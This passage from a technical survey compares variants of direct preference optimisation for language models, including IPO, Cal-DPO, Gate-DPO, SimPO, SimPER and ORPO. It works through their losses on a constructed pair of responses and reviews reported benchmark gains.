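| SLIME | sum of three terms on token log-probabilities | 1.18 | 1.07 | seven, but no β |

### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in the paper that showed how DPO's KL penalty can fail. Their more general objective maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the KL divergence, where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the model's response to one from the source of the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(p) = log[p / (1 − p)] and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. That function has no upper limit, so IPO replaces it with Ψ(p) = p, which cannot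 exceed 1. IPO also does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that it can therefore represent circular preferences.

The resulting loss is the squared distance between the margin and 1/(2β). This target comes from counting every labelled pair once in each order. The margin should be 1/β with the chosen response first and 0 with the rejected response first. The value halfway between them minimises the total squared error.

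At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats. If there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and labellers always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases. If only 80% of labels favour the first response, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 is 3 nats for IPO and 14 for DPO.

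IPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's until the margin reaches the target, then reverses. Both states of the worked pair have a margin of 7 and a target of 5, so the loss is (7 − 5)² = 4 in both. The next step would narrow the margin by lowering the log-probability of the chosen response and raising that of the rejected one. In state B the chosen response has already lost 10 nats, and IPO would lower it further.

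*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies the underlying limitation of IPO, which keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities close to its reference value but does not do the same for each response's own probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a simple example in an appendix. If there are three possible responses and the dataset compares only the first two, the loss fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third free to take any share of the probability. IPO therefore has infinitely many optima, including some that move most of the probability to a response nobody judged.

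A finite target can also be too small to reverse the order in which the model initially ranks two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. In the worked pair, the chosen response starts 50 nats below the rejected one, so it is still 45 nats below when the margin reaches 5. Reversing that order would take a β below 0.01, but may not be desirable here because the gap mostly reflects length.

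Published versions of IPO differ by constant factors, which makes loss values and learning rates hard to compare. The version in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a loss of 4 for both states. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply this by β, giving 0.4. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts β inside the square, giving 0.04.

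Two other variants account for wrong labels. Conservative DPO assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and adds (1 − ε) times the DPO loss for the recorded order to ε times the loss for the reversed order. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when β times the margin is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2, so it too has a finite target margin, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1. Robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. Its average over random label errors equals the DPO loss on correct labels. But for a pair with a single label, robust DPO has no finite optimum, and its gradient does not approach zero as the margin grows, whereas DPO's does. Both variants depend only on the margin, so neither can distinguish state A from state B. Both also require an estimate of ε, which developers rarely know.

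### Keeping the chosen response likely

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add an NLL term, the SFT loss on the chosen response. Mouiche and Bahi describe one such method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), as DPO plus an imitation loss. The NLL term pushes the chosen response up with constant strength, even as DPO's own push fades with a growing margin.

The strength of the NLL term depends on whether it is averaged or summed over the response's tokens. In state B, DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with a strength of βw = 0.033 each. With α = 1, an NLL term averaged over the chosen response's 100 tokens adds 0.01 to the upward push. In the earlier example, where the squared gradient lengths are 4 and 9 and their inner product is 5, DPO alone changed the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by −1 and −4. Adding the averaged NLL term makes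 the changes +0.2 and −2.5, so the chosen response now gains slightly. Summing the NLL term over tokens instead adds 1 to the upward push, about 30 times DPO's contribution, which makes training close to plain SFT.

The drawback is that the model imitates the chosen text, including its mistakes and style. The probability of the rejected response also falls less than it would under DPO, because the added push on the chosen response partly raises the probability of both.

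DPO-Positive, introduced by Pal and colleagues in 2024, is meant to limit this imitation. It subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In state A the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. In state B the chosen response is 10 nats below its reference value, so the margin of 7 becomes 7 − 10λ. If λ is greater than 0.7, state B has a higher loss than the untrained model. With λ = 5, an illustrative value, the adjusted margin is −43 and the loss is 4.3. The upward push on the chosen response is then six times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, and the weight w rises from 0.33 to 0.99.

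The penalty stops applying once the chosen response is back at its reference probability. Because it applies to the response's total log-probability, some tokens can still become much less likely if others become more likely. The penalty also adds a coefficient, λ, whose effect changes abruptly at the reference probability.

### Pointwise targets

Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) adds two squared terms to a logistic loss (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). One pulls the chosen log-ratio towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls the rejected log-ratio towards −1/(2β). At β = 0.1, these targets are +5 and −5. The two terms sum to (2 − 5)² + (−5 + 5)² = 9 in state A and (−10 − 5)² + (−17 + 5)² = 369 in state B. In state B, both log-ratios are below their targets, so the calibration terms push the probabilities of both responses up.

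The logistic part of Cal-DPO's loss leaves out β, so at a margin of 7 it contributes only 0.001. The loss is therefore almost entirely a regression on the two log-ratios when they are near their targets. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, the chosen log-ratio fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept rising under Cal-DPO. They saw the same pattern on Reddit summaries.

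Xiao and colleagues prove that Cal-DPO leads to the optimal model when the calibration terms use the true reward of every response. Preference data don't include these rewards, so in practice Cal-DPO assumes +1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. A pair of nearly equal answers therefore has the same targets as a pair with one excellent and one useless answer. The targets also apply to whole responses, so the log-probability of a 10-token answer must change as much in total as that of a 1,000-token one. Cal-DPO adds no coefficient, but it assumes much more about the data than DPO.

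*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes a milder approach. Its APO-Zero loss passes each scaled log-ratio through a separate sigmoid, with a minus sign for the chosen response. The push on each response is strongest when its log-ratio is zero and weakens as the log-ratio moves away from zero in either direction. In state B, the push on the chosen response is 1.5 times as strong as the push on the rejected one, which favours recovery. However, the push on the chosen response is weaker in state B than in state A, even though the response has further to recover, whereas Cal-DPO's pull on it is five times as strong in state B as in state A.

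At the very start of training, APO-Zero pushes the two responses with equal force, as DPO does, so the chosen response's probability can still fall at first. But in tests on four datasets, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that APO-Zero consistently produced higher log-ratios than DPO for both responses.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO this point, z₀, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. The loss falls as a desirable response's log-ratio rises further above z₀ or an undesirable one's falls further below it.

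KTO weights the two labels separately, so developers can compensate when one is much rarer, and *MR-Align* (2025) describes it as robust to such imbalance. KTO is also less sensitive than DPO to wrong labels that strongly contradict the model's implicit reward. As the contradiction grows, KTO's update shrinks, whereas DPO's weight w approaches 1.

If z₀ is zero, both weights are 1 and the data are paired, KTO's loss for the two responses is APO-Zero's plus 1, so the two losses have the same gradient. In practice z₀ is usually above zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that KTO then pushes the chosen response above its reference probability, while the rejected response can end up above or below its own. KTO does not use the information that one answer to a prompt was better than another. The right label for an answer also depends on the model being trained, since an answer that would improve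 a weak model might make a strong one worse. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g, which falls towards zero as that response becomes very unlikely. The sequence-level version calculates the geometric mean s of the rejected response's token probabilities and sets g = σ(50(s − 0.10)). A second version uses the 10% quantile of the token probabilities and a threshold of 0.005 to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response. Training treats g as a constant, so the gradient does not push the model to change the gate.

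The rejected response's mean token probability is 22% in state A and 18% in state B. Both are well above 10%, so the gate is almost fully open and the losses are 0.404 and 0.416. The gate would be half closed only if the rejected response's log-probability fell to −115, which is 45 nats below its reference value. Gate-DPO is designed to counter the squeezing effect and makes no direct use of the chosen response's probability, so its loss is only slightly different in state B.

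A closing gate weakens the push on the rejected response. It also reduces the effective margin, which keeps w larger and lets the chosen response keep gaining probability. Entanglement limits the benefit. In the example with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, a half-closed gate raises the chosen log-probability by 1.5 and the rejected one by 0.5, in units of C. Mouiche and Bahi derive this possibility and use it to explain why the rejected response's probability rose slightly in some LLaMA-7B runs.

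The next table shows their measurements for Pythia-410M, trained for several passes over 5,000 dialogue pairs. The numbers are average changes in log-probability from the SFT model, in nats.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
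| Gate-DPO, token-level | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 | 8.9 |
| Cal-DPO with token-level gate | +1.6 | −5.6 | −2.1 | 7.2 |

Gating had a clear effect here, but Cal-DPO achieved most of it without a gate. DPO-Shift, a variant that scales down every rejected log-ratio by a common schedule, helped little, and the chosen response's log-probability still fell by 10.6 nats. With Gate-DPO, the chosen response became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The benefit varied widely. For LLaMA-7B on the same dialogue data, plain DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06 nats, so there was almost no drop to correct.

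There is much less evidence that the gate improves the text itself. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred gated models to their ungated counterparts in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but Mouiche and Bahi used only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish the smaller gains from chance. They leave standard benchmarks and human judgements to future work.

SLIME goes further and sometimes pushes the rejected response's tokens up. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and add three terms:

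- an NLL term with a weight of 0.1, which raises the chosen response's log-probability;
- a penalty on unlikely tokens in the rejected response, 0.1 times the average of softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, where p is a token's probability and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z);
- a margin term, max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)), where Δ is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's.

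The margin term is exactly zero once Δ reaches 1.5, so it then stops widening the gap, unlike DPO's loss. In state A, assuming every rejected token is equally likely, the upward push on the chosen response is about 18% stronger than the downward push on the rejected one.

With the default settings and the same assumption, SLIME gives state B a lower loss than state A, 1.07 against 1.18. The rejected response is shorter, so the same drop in total log-probability widens the gap per token, and the NLL term is too weak to offset this. If one rejected token accounts for all 12 nats that separate state B from state A, however, the second term rises to about 1.1 and the total loss to 2.1, above that of state A. SLIME therefore guards well against a collapse in the probability of individual tokens, but less well against a slow decline spread evenly across them.

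Afanasyev and Iov report benchmark scores but no curves of the chosen response's probability, so they do not show directly that SLIME prevents displacement. Their ablations, which remove one part of the loss at a time, suggest that the NLL term matters most. Removing it lowered Gemma3-4B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded out of 10, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. They tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on one dataset, and acknowledge that the seven extra coefficients need tuning.

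### Why stable probabilities are not enough

Raising the chosen response's probability is useful only if the chosen response is better than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers typically score 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen answer scores 8 and the rejected one scores 6. The labels are correct, but imitating the chosen answers would make the model worse. This problem is common in practice. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

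For such data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-Down, which lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one more than the chosen. Its loss is σ(βa) − σ(β(a − b)), which is −0.12 in state A and −0.40 in state B. APO-Down therefore favours state B, whereas Cal-DPO favours state A. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on existing UltraFeedback answers, APO-Down's best checkpoint gained 2.7 points on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, and APO-Zero's gained 0.8. On a later version of the test the two were nearly equal, at 4.8 and 4.7, so this evidence is only suggestive.

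A stronger result comes from two datasets in which GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen responses and Llama-3-8B-Instruct the rejected ones. GPT-4-turbo made small corrections to Llama's answers in the first dataset and wrote new answers to the same prompts in the second. The log-probabilities of held-out responses followed very similar paths during training on either dataset. But with APO-Zero, the best checkpoint trained on the corrections gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, while the best one trained on the new answers lost 1.70 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the responses, which lower the loss as effectively as real improvements do.

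Such curves reveal little partly because the probabilities are so small. In state A the chosen response's log-probability has risen from −120 to −118, but the model will still practically never write that exact text. Training improves the output only if it also changes the many similar responses that the model might actually write, and the pair's log-probabilities do not measure this. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, adding an NLL term to DPO lowered its average win rate from 64.4% to 62.3% on summaries and from 64.3% to 60.3% on dialogue.

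## Variants built on length normalisation and target margins

DPO and most of the variants above add up log-probabilities over a whole response. Another family of losses averages them per token. Several also require a minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and most drop the reference model. Averaging removes one way of exploiting length, but it does not stop the chosen response from losing probability. In the worked pair, most of these losses are lower in state B, where the chosen response has lost probability, than in state A.

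### Length-normalised DPO

To counter DPO's sensitivity to length, length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

loss = −log σ( β · { a/n_c − b/n_r } ).

Here a and b are again the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and n_c and n_r are their lengths in tokens. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) introduced this loss as LN-DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) give the same formula in *SimPO*, and *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, credits it to *SimPO*.

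In the earlier example of length exploitation, raising the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1 nats added 5 to DPO's margin. With length normalisation, each response's average log-probability rises by 0.1, so the loss doesn't change. Nor does it change if the log-probability of every token in both responses falls by an equal amount, so the loss still doesn't penalise this kind of displacement.

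*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits LN-DPO with more concise answers and more stable training. But the benefit seems to depend on the data. Meng and colleagues found that length normalisation improved DPO on a dataset with a strong length bias, but made it worse on pairs of responses with similar lengths.

Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. For two responses of 50 tokens each, β = 5 has the same effect as β = 0.1 in DPO. For two responses of 500 tokens each, it has the same effect as β = 0.01. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used β = 5 for seven of its eight models and 0.5 for the smallest. It also wrongly describes ordinary DPO as inherently length-normalised, although DPO's formula does not divide by length.

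### SimPO and the gap it requires

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores a response by its average log-probability per token, m, and has no reference model. It also subtracts a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ( β · (m_c − m_r) − γ ).

Length normalisation makes it practical to drop the reference model. In the worked pair, a loss that compared summed log-probabilities directly would start with the chosen response 50 nats behind, and training would push the model to close that gap by making long responses more likely. With average log-probabilities, the chosen response starts slightly ahead.

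When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation from SimPO, the model began to write long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. For DPO it was 0.59, which suggests that DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length.

The weight on a pair's gradient is σ(γ − β · (m_c − m_r)). It falls to one half when the gap m_c − m_r reaches γ/β, so this ratio is the target per-token gap. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the target is 0.5 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 1.65 times as high for the chosen response as for the rejected one. Training continues to widen the gap beyond that point, and the weight falls to about 1% of its initial value only at a gap of about 3 nats. Li and colleagues used this larger figure when they found that SimPO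 could collapse in long runs.

The table shows the settings that Meng and colleagues chose after tuning.

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β (nats per token) | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
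| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, data labelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The required gap varies almost sevenfold, so a value that suits one model may suit another poorly. Searches often cover a narrower range. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried four combinations, with β from 2 to 10 and γ from 1 to 3, but the ratio γ/β was always either 0.3 or 0.5. At a fixed ratio, β determines how abruptly the weight changes around the required gap.

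SimPO's β is not comparable with DPO's, because it multiplies a difference between average log-probabilities per token, while DPO's multiplies a difference between totals over the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens, β = 2 in SimPO scales changes in log-probability as β = 0.02 would in DPO. DPO's β also comes from the strength of a KL penalty, which SimPO lacks. Even so, Meng and colleagues found that a higher β kept models trained with either method closer to the starting model, though the effect was stronger for DPO.

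A larger target margin γ made SimPO rank held-out pairs more accurately but lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. As γ increased, win rates rose and then fell on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, saw the same rise and fall, and found that a larger γ made answers longer.

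Adding a reference model to SimPO is equivalent to giving each pair its own target margin, which is γ plus β times the reference model's per-token gap. Length-normalised DPO is the case where γ is zero. In the worked pair, the reference model's gap is 0.2, so length-normalised DPO with β = 5 has a target margin of 1.

Length-normalised DPO therefore requires the model to widen its initial gap on each pair, and gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. SimPO requires the same gap for every pair, so its initial weights vary between pairs. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair that the SFT model already ranks as labelled, by 0.6 nats per token, starts with a weight of 0.45, and one that it ranks the other way by the same amount starts with 0.90. SimPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the SFT model ranks contrary to the label, and some of those labels are probably wrong.

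### The worked pair

| | Chosen, average log-probability | Rejected, average log-probability | Length-normalised DPO, β = 5 | SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1.20 | −1.40 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| State A | −1.18 | −1.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| State B | −1.30 | −1.74 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

DPO has the same loss in both states, but these two losses are lower in state B. Each response's log-probability is 12 nats lower in state B than in state A. That is a drop of 0.12 nats per token for the chosen response, which has 100 tokens, and 0.24 for the rejected one, which has 50. The two losses fall because the gap between the per-token averages grows from 0.32 to 0.44.

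The result depends on which response is longer. If the chosen response had 50 tokens and the rejected one 100, with the same log-ratios, length-normalised DPO would give a loss of 0.49 in state A and 0.77 in state B. If the lengths were equal, the two states would again have the same loss.

The gradients depend on length in the same way. Length normalisation divides the gradient of each response's total log-probability by the response's length, so in the worked pair the rejected response's gradient gets twice the weight of the chosen one's. In the earlier example of entanglement, where the squared gradient norms were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 2, a DPO step made the chosen response more likely. If the chosen and rejected responses had the worked pair's lengths of 100 and 50, a length-normalised step would leave the chosen response's probability unchanged, because 4/100 − 2/50 = 0.

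So length normalisation can fail to prevent displacement and can even reward it. One constructed pair cannot show how often this happens. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *SimPER* that the chosen responses became less likely under SimPO at every setting they tried in real runs with Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, but they did not measure how much of the fall was due to length.

### A different margin for each pair

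AlphaDPO makes SimPO's target margin depend on the pair. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, argue that a constant γ ignores how much pairs differ in the strength of the preference and in noise. Their loss is

loss = −log σ( β · (m_c − m_r) − [ γ + α · M* ] ).

M is β times DPO's margin, a − b, and M* is M standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. A pair whose margin is one standard deviation above the mean has a target of γ + α, and a pair one standard deviation below has a target of γ − α. AlphaDPO therefore sets higher targets for pairs that the model has already learned to separate and lower targets for pairs it has learned less well, which may include wrongly labelled ones.

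Training treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by lowering the target instead of meeting it. When Wu and colleagues let the gradient flow through the bracket, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 58.7% to 2.7%, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 32.3% to 27.2%.

The theoretical justification is weaker than the ablation. Wu and colleagues interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability, and derive γ from that model. But such a model gives every response the same average log-probability, so γ would be zero after length normalisation. They also write that the method aligns with DPO at α = 1, but in their formula before normalisation, the trained model's probabilities then cancel out of the loss value, which does not happen in DPO.

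Their measurements are more informative. When they raised α, the KL divergence from the reference model stayed stable or was slightly lower than SimPO's, and the log-probability of the chosen responses barely changed. But M is the same in states A and B of the worked pair, so AlphaDPO sets the same target in both and, like SimPO, has a lower loss in state B.

### Changing the shape of the score

AlphaPO, a separate method despite the similar name, changes how a probability becomes a score. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log p equals m. SimPO's score is β · log p. Gupta and colleagues replace it with

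score = β · (1 − p^(−α)) / α

and keep the target margin. As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. The push on a response's average log-probability is proportional to p^(−α), so with a positive α the less likely response receives the stronger push. In a wrongly ordered pair this is the chosen response, which helps it to recover. In a correctly ordered pair it is the rejected one.

α also changes the total strength of the update. In a one-token example from the paper, the gradient for a correctly ordered pair is 1.26 at α = 0, 1.63 at α = 0.25, 0.44 at α = 1 and almost zero at α = 2. For the same pair in the wrong order, it grows from 3.4 at α = 0 to 383 at α = 2. A large positive α concentrates training on wrongly ordered pairs, which is risky if many labels are wrong.

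When Gupta and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 on Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B, likelihood displacement was largest near zero and smaller towards both extremes. The best AlpacaEval 2 results came from a slightly positive α, not from the setting with the least displacement. In the worked pair with α = 0.25, β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 0.75 in state A and 0.56 in state B, so the new shape does not remove state B's advantage. Any protection has to come from how the updates change over many pairs.

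SimPER has no tuning coefficients in its loss:

loss = −p_c + p_r.

The inverse of p is the response's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Apart from a constant, p is AlphaPO's score at α = −1 and β = 1, but SimPER uses it without the log-sigmoid or a target margin. SimPER pushes each average log-probability up or down in proportion to p, so the downward push weakens as the rejected response becomes unlikely. DPO lacks this property at the level of tokens, which contributes to the squeezing effect. SimPER's drawbacks are that it also pushes a chosen response up only weakly if that response has become unlikely, and that it has no weight to reduce the update once a pair is in the right order.

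In the worked pair, SimPER's loss is also slightly lower in state B (−0.097) than in state A (−0.084). Xiao and colleagues found that chosen responses lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO at any setting they tried. They also prove that SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) between the model and the source of the chosen responses. The proof leaves out length normalisation, so it does not cover the loss they use. Developers still have to choose a learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

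### The odds-ratio loss

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only, and found that the rejected responses became more likely too. They therefore add a penalty to the SFT loss:

loss = −m_c − λ · log σ( log [ p_c / (1 − p_c) ] − log [ p_r / (1 − p_r) ] ).

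The first term is the average NLL of the chosen response. The second compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two responses. *RainbowPO* (2024) likens ORPO to contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which also combines an SFT loss with a comparison without a reference model, but CPO uses summed log-probabilities.

Odds exaggerate differences between probabilities, especially when the probabilities are high. In state A the two log-probabilities per token differ by 0.32, while the log-odds differ by 0.43. A smaller gap between the responses is therefore enough to make the loss small. Hong and colleagues argue that this milder contrast suits a model that is still learning the domain, because a stronger one would suppress the rejected response's tokens too much.

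With λ = 0.1, the value used for Mistral 7B, the NLL term dominates ORPO's loss. In state A, the upward push on the chosen response's total log-probability is about ten times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. Unlike the other losses worked through here, ORPO's is lower in state A (1.23) than in state B (1.34). Only a λ above about 2.4 would reverse this. The protection comes from the NLL term and has the same drawback as adding that term to DPO.

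### Training without a reference model

Dropping the reference model has modest practical benefits. On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO. ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, while DPO needs four. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that computing DPO's reference log-probabilities in advance eliminates the memory saving. Part of the time saving remains.

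The main argument for SimPO is that training should improve the quantity that matters during generation, which is the average log-probability of a response's tokens. DPO's score instead depends on a reference model that plays no part in generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability as its score.

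The argument applies best to beam search, which compares whole candidate texts by their average log-probability. Sampling picks one token at a time and never computes that average. Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers, so agreement between the training score and generation explains SimPO's results there at most indirectly. Xiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they added a reference model to SimPER, using Llama-3-8B after SFT, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 51.0% to 45.2%, although a few other scores rose slightly.

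The case against SimPO is that nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that SimPO could diverge drastically from the initial model, and warns that this could damage abilities the preference data do not cover. It recommends length-normalised DPO where that risk matters, even though SimPO did better on most of its measures. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in their tuned runs, but accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

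They reply that a low learning rate and varied data keep the model close to its starting point in practice, and they train for only one pass over the data. Gupta and colleagues likewise measured little divergence for SimPO and AlphaPO. Gupta's group also found that drifting further from the starting model did not necessarily improve win rates, and recommended stopping early. How low the learning rate must be depends on the model, as SimPO's results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct show. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

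| Learning rate (millionths) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.4 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1.0 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The highest learning rate gave the best conversational score but lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. Meng and colleagues released the model from that run. For Gemma-2-9B, a similar range of learning rates made little difference to any of these scores.

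A reference model might not have prevented the loss. In an earlier comparison with a different test set-up, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO. DPO's implicit KL penalty evidently gave no extra protection there, at least at the β chosen for conversational performance. In a later version of the experiment, adding an SFT loss to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

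## Gains reported by the papers that introduced the variants

Most papers that introduce a variant report that it beats DPO by several percentage points on chat benchmarks. Rival groups have reproduced some of these gains, so they are not all due to chance. But many are no larger than the differences between the scores that different groups report for DPO itself, and they often shrink or disappear when the benchmark changes.

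### The usual experiment

A typical paper introducing a variant trains models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and uses a language model to judge their answers. In half of their 2024 tests of SimPO, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on example dialogues and then trained it on existing UltraFeedback preference pairs. In the other half, they started with an existing chat model, generated five answers with it to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for training. Later papers reused these set-ups and often the data.

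In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

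Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, but it compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, and the standard score has no correction for length. With Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO scored 22.6% and SimPO 21.0%, but CPO's answers were about 50% longer.

The standard error of a trained model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate is about 0.9 to 1.4 points. If two models each have a standard error of 1.4 points and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance. The gap's true error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same prompts. On Arena-Hard, the 95% interval around a score of 34% extends about 2 points either way. These figures leave out the variation between training seeds.

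### SimPO's results

The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard, all in per cent. "Better labels" means that a stronger reward model chose the pairs, as it did for Gemma.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
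| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better labels | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 22.3 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in every row. On Arena-Hard, it leads by 4.7 to 7.5 points for the three weaker starting models but by at most 1.3 points in the last three rows, which is within the error. With the better labels, DPO and SimPO have the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 47.5%, and SimPO's length-controlled lead comes entirely from its shorter answers.

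The ablations suggest that length normalisation accounts for most of SimPO's gain. With Mistral 7B after SFT, removing it lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.5% to 11.9%, while setting the target margin to zero lowered the score to 16.8%. Adding length normalisation to DPO raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 21.0%, nearly matching SimPO's. With Mistral 7B Instruct, whose training pairs had little length bias, the same addition lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, and removing the target margin lowered SimPO's by only 1.2 points.

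Meng and colleagues also tuned and tested seven other losses. Six of them, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four of the original starting models. The seventh, Park and colleagues' length-penalised DPO, beat plain DPO with three of the four, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Meng and colleagues had no stake in how these older losses compared with DPO, so this result is more credible than a comparison involving their own method, SimPO. It also conflicts with some earlier claims, such as the report by KTO's inventors that KTO matched or exceeded DPO.

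### Later method papers

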